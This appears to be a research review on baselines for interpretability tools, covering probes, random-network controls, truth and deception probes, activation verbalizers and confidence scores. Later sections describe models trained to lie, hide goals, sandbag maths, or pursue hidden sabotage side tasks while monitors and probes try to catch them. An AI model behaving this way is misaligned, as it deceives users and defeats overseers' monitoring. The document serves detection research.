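To get a useful comparison, Pimentel and colleagues leave the labels alone and remove something from the activations. Their control function c keeps the identity of the word and discards its context. They define

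gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The added information I(T; R | c(R)) is how much a reader who already knows the word learns about its tag from the context. The estimates for BERT cover eleven languages, and each comes from the best of 50 trained probes. The word-only comparison uses fastText, a standard set of word vectors.

For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages and never exceeded 9% of the total uncertainty about the tag. For the type of grammatical link between two words, the gain was positive in all eleven languages, with a maximum of 12% in English. A word's part of speech can usually be predicted from the word alone, so a probe that tags parts of speech accurately shows little about how a model uses context.

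Some of the estimates were negative, such as −4.2% in Turkish. A true gain can't be negative, because c(R) comes entirely from R. The tags were harder for the probes to extract from BERT than from fastText with the data available. So difficulty affected even a measure designed to ignore it, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers work on defining ease of extraction. One way to do so is the usable-information measure published the same year, which limits predictors to a chosen family.

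Pimentel and colleagues also defend memorisation. The best method for a control task is to look up the tag each word had in the training data and guess the most common tag for new words, which needs no training. Choosing probes by their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at remembering words, although knowing that "dog" is usually a noun is part of knowing English. This is a fair objection to choosing probes this way, but a weaker one to reporting the control score beside the real one, which still helps readers see how much a probe could have achieved by memorising.

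A control score can also reflect the model's representation, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. Random tags still depend on the word, and activations identify the word, so the model's representation can help the probe score well on them.

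*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues, from both theory and experiments, that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent for choosing a probe. The two baselines aren't interchangeable for other purposes, because random labels can't show whether training put the information in the representations.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how difficult it is for a probe to predict labels from activations. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations are clearly related to the labels, a short message is enough.

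In the version that is easier to implement, called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no help from the activations. With K possible labels, each costs log₂K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, starting from the same random seed.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits, so good predictions make the message shorter.
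4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time, until Bob has all the labels.

The total number of bits is the description length. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples saves bits on almost the whole dataset, while one that has to memorise thousands of words uses more bits because it makes a long series of bad predictions first, even if it ends up just as accurate. In the other version, variational coding, the total includes the bits Alice needs to send the probe's weights, so a complicated probe adds more bits than a simple one.

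Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large two-layer probe. The code lengths below are in thousands of bits and come from online coding.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

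On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to send. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Variational coding also removes units the probe doesn't need. For probes on the first layer, each of the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units, of which 55 and 35 remained for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

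They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights were random in the layers above the word vectors. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the first layer's accuracy was 97.8% in the trained model and 95.7% in the random one. The code lengths differed much more clearly, at 192 and 294 thousand bits. The code length for the word vectors alone was 462 thousand bits, so even random layers helped a lot, presumably by mixing in information about neighbouring words.

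Code length doesn't always give a clear result. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, variational coding of ELMo's second layer needed 56.8 thousand bits for the trained model and 54.3 thousand for the random one, a slight advantage for the random model. Online coding favored the trained model, at 55 thousand bits against 65 thousand. But the two methods agree in most of the comparisons, and description length replaces two arbitrary choices, the size of the probe and the amount of training data, with a single number that accounts for both.

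### Three experiments with a hundred random networks

None of these studies gives a p-value for the comparison with untrained networks, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does in three experiments. Each experiment trains the same kind of probe on a real model and on 100 randomised copies, then ranks the real model's score at each layer among the copies' scores. The scores come from ten-fold cross-validation, in which the probe trains on nine-tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth has been predicted.

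The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence and trained a linear probe on the averages. No layer of BERT differed significantly from the random copies, though BERT's advantage over them grew in the later layers. The test may have been too small to confirm a modest advantage, since an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 sentences, for example, has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

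For parts of speech, the researchers trained one probe per layer on 500 labelled sentences. All layers looked impressive compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. But only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random copies, and the differences were much smaller. The result that remained under this stricter baseline agrees with earlier studies, which also found that parts of speech are easiest to read from the middle layers.

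The last experiment repeats part of a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which predicted the locations of places from language models' activations. The experiment uses Pythia-160m, a small language model, and a linear probe that predicts latitude and longitude from the activations for a place's name. The score is R², the share of the variation in location that the probe accounts for. Here the randomised copies of the model keep its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer), and only the layers above them are random.

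The embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which makes sense because parts of names carry geography. For example, "shire" suggests England and "ville" suggests France or North America. Random layers gradually lowered the score to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was statistically clear, with a Z of about 25. Z is the number of standard deviations between the real score and the random copies' average, using the standard deviation of the copies' scores.

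The Z of 25 is large mainly because the random copies' scores were so similar to one another. The embeddings had a Z of about 100 against random guessing. So Pythia's layers learn something about where places are, but most of the information the probe uses is already in the tokens of the name.

### Why random networks keep so much

A BERT with entirely random weights still gives every word its own fixed vector. Ignoring word order, the average over a review is then

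average = Σ (share of the review made up by word v) × (vector of word v)

An untrained network's representation of a review is a compressed list of word counts. A probe trained on enough labelled reviews can learn to associate the vector for "terrible" with negative reviews, even though nothing in the network connects the word to its meaning.

Further random layers don't erase this information. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a random square matrix W. W almost always has an inverse, so a probe with weights wW⁻¹ on Wx gives exactly the same scores as a probe with weights w on x. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, which distort the input, but models like BERT add each layer's output to its input, so much of the original vector remains.

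*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for meaningful features in individual dimensions of three language models and repeats the search on copies with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between the input vectors that survive random projection. The effect was strongest in Mistral 7B, which has the smallest vocabulary of the three.

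If this explanation is right, an untrained network should fail when the answer isn't readily available from the tokens. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trains models to follow a chain of links between 16 items for several steps, and trains probes to read the item reached after each step. On an untrained model, the probes stayed within 0.008 of chance accuracy at every layer and step. Finding the item takes computation that random weights don't perform, so a successful probe on this task is good evidence that training mattered. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an accuracy of at most 0.19, which is three times the chance level of 1/16 and a reason to measure the shuffled baseline as well as calculate it.

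When a probe does as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, the information is present in both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about BERT's early and late layers, which failed the part-of-speech test although tags are easy to read from them. The test measures only what training added to the input. Probes with the same accuracy can also get their answers in different ways. A probe on ELMo's second layer was as accurate as one on the untrained LSTM, but was much less able to memorise words.

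Comparing a trained model with only one random copy can also mislead. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* compared models trained on brain recordings with untrained copies. The untrained copy matched or beat the trained model for three of six models at recognising sleep stages and three of six at recognising emotions. But two random copies of the same network differed in score by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115, with scores of 0.857 and 0.741. At detecting brain responses to events, five of the six trained models scored higher than their untrained copies, by 0.032 to 0.065. With only one untrained copy, leads of that size are hard to tell from the effect of a copy that happened to score low.

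### Probes that pass in 2026

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses tasks in which a network must keep track of something as it reads a sequence. These include Parity, where it tracks whether a running count is odd or even, and Dyck, where it tracks nested brackets. Each position has a correct label, and the researchers shuffled whole sequences of labels between examples to train control probes. Some labels are more common at certain positions, and a probe could exploit that pattern. Shuffling whole sequences preserves the pattern, so the control probes can exploit it too.

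Over ten shuffles and three trained copies of each model, the control probes' average accuracy on Parity stayed close to chance, between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. On Dyck, the real probes scored 1.000 and the controls about 0.24. The real probes' lowest score was 0.938, on a task that tracks rearrangements of three objects, where the controls scored about 0.18. Luck or memorisation could not plausibly explain gaps this large.

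Control tasks must be adapted when the examples aren't words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from a model's written reasoning. The researchers copy these activations into a run where the model answers directly, and use a probe to predict which ones will correct the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang gave every "dog" the same tag. Another shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position.

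All 50 probes had positive selectivity against this second control. Selectivity averaged 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so the probes detect something besides position.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, symbols generated by a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random and can only be inferred from the symbols, as an observer might infer the weather from what people are wearing. The researchers trained linear probes to read an ideal observer's belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, from the language model's activations. With three hidden states, and with activations reduced to the 243 directions along which they vary most, the probes could read this belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward.

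Dai and colleagues check whether their probe, which has 243 inputs, scores well only because it is flexible enough to fit anything. They shuffle the beliefs across the training examples, refit the probe with the same settings and test it on unshuffled data. The shuffle leaves nothing to learn except the average belief, which gives an R² of zero. With about 3,300 training sequences, ordinary regression would overfit enough to lower the expected R² to about −0.08, but the researchers' method penalizes large weights, which keeps it closer to zero. An R² near 1 on new sequences is far higher than this kind of flexibility could produce.

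Passing the shuffle test doesn't show that Qwen uses the belief. Dai and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations at one position with those from a different sequence, to see whether the model's next prediction changed to match. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, probes on layers 0 to 2 had a high R², but replacing the entire activation there didn't shift the prediction, while replacing it in later layers did. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also easy to read, but the replacement failed entirely.

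## Truth and deception probes against random directions and text-only readers

Nobody can label which statements a language model represents as true with the confidence that linguists have when labeling parts of speech by hand. A model that gives a wrong answer may not represent the right one, or may represent it but be reproducing a common mistake. Some of the best-known work on truth probes therefore tries to avoid using labels.

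### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). The researcher writes out a yes/no question with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations on each text. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, the researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

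Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, grows as the probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are true move away from summing to 1. If "Yes" has probability 0.9, for example, "No" should have probability 0.1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has no consistency loss, so the second term, the confidence loss, adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The total loss per question is 0.25 for that probe and 0.01 for one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1. CCS needs no labels because neither term uses the right answer. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both terms.

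The loss can't distinguish true from false, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every question leaves it unchanged. The researchers scored both readings on the test set and kept the better one. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each label came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

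### Random probes and arbitrary features

Fabien Roger tested CCS against random probes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), which the original paper had not done. He gave the probes CCS's usual random starting weights and did not train them. They averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Roger used two of the original paper's models, and only datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%, so the conditions favoured random probes.

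Keeping the better of a probe's two readings guarantees at least 50% accuracy, because a probe that is right 30% of the time becomes one that is right 70% of the time. But this explains little of the random probes' 75% average. Most of the original test sets had 400 questions, so guesses unrelated to the truth would usually score between 47% and 53%, and flipping those below 50% would raise the average only to about 52%. To average 75%, random probes must land far above or below 50% before flipping, which can happen when two groups of texts differ in many ways at once. The random probe therefore measures how easy the dataset is, and comparing CCS with 50% overstates what its training contributes.

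One of the researchers behind CCS replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts errors fivefold, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are reasonable. The random baseline reduces the gain from CCS but doesn't eliminate it.

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction for truth. After training one probe, Roger trained a second at right angles to it, then a third at right angles to both, and so on up to 20. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. But removing the line between the average activations of true and false texts reduced accuracy to about 50%. Each of the 20 probes must therefore overlap a little with that line, rather than use a separate copy of the information. This makes CCS a poor tool for experiments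 that remove a model's knowledge of the truth to see what changes, since removing the direction CCS finds would leave nearly all of that knowledge in place.

A constant prediction is another useful baseline. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of 0.2, the lowest any constant can achieve. On new questions, the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this. They often gave both "Yes" and "No" a high probability, so their accuracy can't come from having learned the logic of negation. They were accurate because they usually gave the right answer the higher probability.

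Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss doesn't favour truth. Let h be 1 if a question has some property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever the property, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero consistency loss and zero confidence loss. A second theorem shows that any probe that outputs intermediate probabilities can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. The theorems show that these wrong probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them.

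The researchers therefore experimented with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy on whether the reviews were positive dropped to 50%. Many of its 50 probes, which differed only in their starting weights, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Simpler methods that look for clusters or for the direction of greatest variation made the same mistakes. A researcher with labels would notice these mistakes, but CCS is meant for questions where nobody has labels.

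*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that after the subtraction step removes the effect of the last word, the most prominent remaining difference between the paired texts may not be knowledge.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses CCS to study how consistently 16 models represent pairs of harmful and safe statements. Its Contradiction Index is roughly the chance that the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14, the index is about 0.20, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 would get 0.5. The paper's other measure, Polar Consistency, is harder to interpret because it is zero both for a perfectly consistent probe and for one that always outputs 0.5.

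The study also has a good control. Some of its safe statements are harmful ones with "not" added, and the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which removes the negation without changing the sentence's length. Scores got worse only in the models that had represented the distinction between safe and harmful statements well, as they should if the probe responds to meaning.

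### What a score below chance can mean

Truth probes can also score well below 50%. One researcher shuffled the weights within each of LLaMA-2-13B's parameters, which keeps the individual values but destroys their arrangement, and then trained probes on the activations. Some probes for whether a statement about a city was true scored below 50% on held-out statements.

The likely cause was the split between training and test data. Suppose a dataset has five true and five false statements about India, and all five true ones but only three false ones land in the training set. A probe can learn that statements about India tend to be true, and will then get the two false statements in the test set wrong. In a small, balanced dataset, any accidental pattern in the training set is reversed in the test set. A larger dataset reduces the problem.

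*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can score near zero even when the model's activations contain the truth in full. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. If a researcher trains the probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same in every example, so the training data can't show which of the two the probe is reading.

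In conversations with rivals, the truthful answer and the prescribed answer are opposites. A probe that follows the prescribed answer will therefore rank the conversations in exactly the wrong order for truth, and its AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. On a Gemma model trained with rewards for deceiving rivals, the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006. With about 150 test conversations, this is about ten standard deviations below chance. A permutation test that counts only high scores as evidence would give a p-value close to 1 and miss this effect.

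Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score didn't mean that the activations lacked information about the truth. These probes also had twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. Because the prompt states the bit, the probes may only be reading a stored copy of the input.

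Retraining a probe for each condition can cause similar confusion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about deceiving rivals and trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each. When these probes were tested for truth on the rival conversations, their AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed how the model represents truth. One probe trained under a separate reference instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 instructions. For the instruction with the largest gap between the new probe and the reference probe, both had been perfect on held-out ally conversations.

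### Deception probes and text monitors

A company can monitor an AI agent by using another language model to check its transcript for anything suspicious. A deception probe usually costs much less to run, but its accuracy means little unless researchers also report the language model's accuracy on the same cases.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. They reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on other kinds of deception, and reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the share caught to 73.2%.

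A more basic problem is that researchers lack examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, the model may be lying, it may have come to represent the sky as green, or it may have learned only to produce the words. In the last two cases the model isn't lying, so a detector that doesn't flag the statement hasn't made an error.

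Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid this by training 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. These models state the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. The researchers compared two activation probes with a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities and a language model that reads the reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5.

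The two probes and the output classifier had medians of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the underlying models to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The reader of the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning reveals the lie, so its score is easier to discount than the drop in the other three methods.

*Liars' Bench*, an earlier benchmark, also found near-chance results in many settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors transferred particularly badly between types of lie when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie, which is where a probe would be most useful. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in probes for plain factual errors. It could only partly confirm earlier findings, and the probes still had difficulty generalising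 to false statements the models had produced themselves.

### Probes that beat text monitors

Probes did much better in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood, usually one that contradicts something earlier in the same transcript. They trained several kinds of probe on it, including some that combine activations from many tokens and six layers.

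They then tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task, such as sabotage, while doing harmless work. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The difference between the probe's two scores shows how suspicious the action is. For comparison, language models read the transcript up to that point and rated the action from 0 to 100.

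On the first benchmark, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. On the second, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was large when few false alarms were allowed, as a monitor in real use requires. On the agent Qwen3.5-397B, with false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the actions from the start of the side task onward than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large language model. On each of the three largest agents, the best probe also flagged more than the agent did when it monitored its own transcript. More training data kept improving the probes, with no sign of levelling off.

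The comparison isn't entirely even, because the text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, while the probe read activations from a model that had its instructions in context. This can't explain the whole result, because the agent already had those instructions before it started on the side task, and its actions from that period counted as innocent. Some of the strongest commercial models also weren't tested properly, since their providers blocked many of the requests. Still, a probe that only matched a large language model would be useful if it ran at a fraction of the cost.

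Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no reader of the text could detect. They asked two versions of a model whether they had a certain hidden goal, and both denied it in the same words. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so only its denial was a lie. A probe distinguished the denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the AUROC was at least 0.904 on five.

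A text-only reader would be at chance here, so the probe detects lies using information in the activations that the text lacks. On a typical model in this test, though, it did no better than the model's own output probabilities. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how much probability it gave to admitting a lie rather than denying it. This score had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

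The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the prompt included an example of the behaviour. Another model promoted a fictional company to business customers only. The probe caught 94% of this model's false denials when the prompt described the user as a business customer, but flagged only 2% when it described a free user. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in that setting. A developer who tests a model before release could miss a goal that becomes active only later.

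The probes also did well at detecting false answers about politically sensitive topics from models developed in China, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. A text reader that knows the facts can also detect these falsehoods, and the labels themselves came from Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the answers. The probes would be most useful to someone whose only available text readers are censored in the same way.

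### Tools that describe activations in words

Some tools turn activations into text instead of a score. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods that feed one model's activations on a text into a second language model, which answers questions about them. For example, the second model might have to name a country's currency when the text mentions only the country. As a baseline, the researchers gave the second model the text without the activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

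| What the second model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token (a method called LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations for one token (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The original text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method did better than a model reading only the text. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and had another model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as LIT on most of the questions, so LIT could be doing well by recovering the input and answering from general knowledge.

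To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers taught the first model invented facts about invented people. The second model had never seen these facts, and both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. In the reverse experiment, only the second model knew the facts, so a faithful description of the first model's activations should not have contained them. LIT still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain the lowest figure but not the highest, which shows that the second model was sometimes describing its own knowledge.

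In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on behaviour that arises without special training. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b. They collected 1,294 claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, and tested each claim by making the edit.

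A language model then had to predict which claims were true. It either saw only the transcript or could also use one of three tools on Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes them in text, and an SAE lists their active features with a label for each. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors.

| Predictor sees | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
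|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| + NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| + SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them hurt Gemini considerably. More tool calls and longer outputs didn't change the result for Claude.

The predictors did use the tools, but the tools' output usually mentioned the prompt feature and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, without connecting them. The NLA's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of the 479 claims where the edit mattered. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so they predicted better than chance, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

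Some of the NLA's descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma filled in a streaming channel's name, "xqc", which it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA described famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, though it had predicted correctly from the transcript alone.

The same kinds of tool have helped in earlier tests on models with an implanted secret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves traces that appear nowhere in the prompt, and so stand out in a tool's output. In their own study, the causes were ordinary features of the prompt, which anyone with access to the model could find by editing it. This makes the test less favourable to tools that read activations. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study,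 one of the researchers expects the tools to help more where such edits are difficult, for example in finding out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. But the researcher also acknowledges that most case studies in developers' published safety reports don't include a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to express it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, has evidence on this. In the main experiment, a language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones. A true account can stand out by its wording alone, so Denamganaï also measured a floor by giving the judge evidence shuffled between conversations. The score is

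gain = (result − floor) / (perfect result − floor)

The judge's gain was 92% to 100% with the transcript. With the NLA's descriptions, it was 12% for one model and about 25% for the other. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation they came from than for ruling out a false detail about it.

A further experiment tested whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had mattered. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who relied on them recovered little of this information. At least for hints, the NLA's descriptions left out information that was present in the activations.

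## Confidence scores: the most confident answers against a random sample

Unlike probes, confidence scores don't require access to a model's layers. People use them to decide which answers to act on and to pick the best of several answers to the same question. A score can be very good at identifying which questions a model gets right and still be no better than random at picking among its answers to a single question.

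### Four ways to measure confidence

A language model gives a probability to each token as it writes an answer. Multiplying these probabilities would penalise long answers, so Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, take their geometric mean:

answer probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.74. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the logarithm of this score, which ranks answers in the same order.

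Token entropy also accounts for the tokens the model could have written instead. At each position it is −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, which comes to 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 50% each and 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%. Researchers average it over the response and treat a low value as confidence. A related score, self-certainty, averages −log p over the most likely tokens, so it is high when one token is much more probable than the others. DeepConf averages the same token scores over only part of the response, such as its last tokens.

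*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that scores like these depend on the kind of text. In all five models tested, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a long word had higher certainty than its first piece. A response with more digits can therefore look more confident whether or not it is right.

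P(True), described earlier, comes from asking the model whether its own answer is right. The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which is usually high. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) analysed stated percentages from 33 models on up to 1,500 exam questions each. The median model stated 90% or higher on 91% of its questions.

### Keeping only the most confident answers

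Selective prediction means acting on an answer only if its confidence is high enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the basic rule of answering only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold, which is set by how bad a mistake would be.

To test a score for this purpose, researchers sort the answers by confidence, keep the top fraction (the coverage) and calculate the error rate among them. They plot this error rate at every coverage. A random ranking gives a flat line on average, because a random subset has the same expected error rate as the full set. The ideal ranking puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a share e of all answers is wrong, the ideal ranking's error rate is zero up to a coverage of 1 − e, and 1 − (1 − e)/coverage beyond that. This table shows both curves for a model that gets 30% of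 answers wrong.

| Coverage | Error, random ranking | Error, ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 22.2% |
| 80% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 70% or less | 30% | 0% |

The curve for any single random ranking fluctuates around the flat line. With 1,000 answers, the standard deviation of its error rate is about 1.4 percentage points at 50% coverage and 6.3 points at 5%, so chance matters most among the most confident answers, as in the earlier example of the top 100. Plotting the curves for many shuffles of the scores shows how much the error rate can vary by chance alone at each coverage.

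Cacioli's data include one clear case of confidence scores beating a random sample. After each answer, researchers asked the model whether it would keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet on being right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.9% of 452 questions, and on 96.9% of the half it was most confident about. The accuracy of a random half has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same selection raised accuracy only from 94.7% to 95.0%.

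A model can also choose which questions to answer by abstaining from the rest. Its error rate alone is then not very informative, because a model that abstains on nearly every question will make few errors. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with prompts that stated a threshold, such as 75%, and told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was lower. At that threshold, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold.

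Moon compares methods at the same coverage. If a model declined 200 questions, its choices are compared with declining the 200 questions that have the lowest P(True). For every 100 questions declined, the models' own choices lost about seven more right answers than choosing by P(True), with a 95% interval from one to twelve. The models' choices did no worse than choosing by a score based on asking the model beforehand whether it knows the answer. Moon warns that comparisons of this kind were fragile, and some changed when a different grader marked the answers.

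### Models whose confidence barely varies

A confidence score that is the same for every answer produces the same flat line as a random ranking. Cacioli proposes checking for this before calculating anything else. The idea comes from personality tests, which include questions designed to catch people who answer "true" to everything.

For a model that keeps or withdraws each answer, the screen needs only two rates: the share of wrong answers the model keeps and the share of right answers it withdraws. The AUROC depends on both:

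AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of right answers kept − share of wrong answers kept)

A model that keeps every answer and a model that withdraws every answer both score 0.5. The separate rates distinguish these cases, which may need different remedies. A model fails the screen if it clearly keeps nearly all its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. It passes only if it keeps right answers significantly more often than wrong ones.

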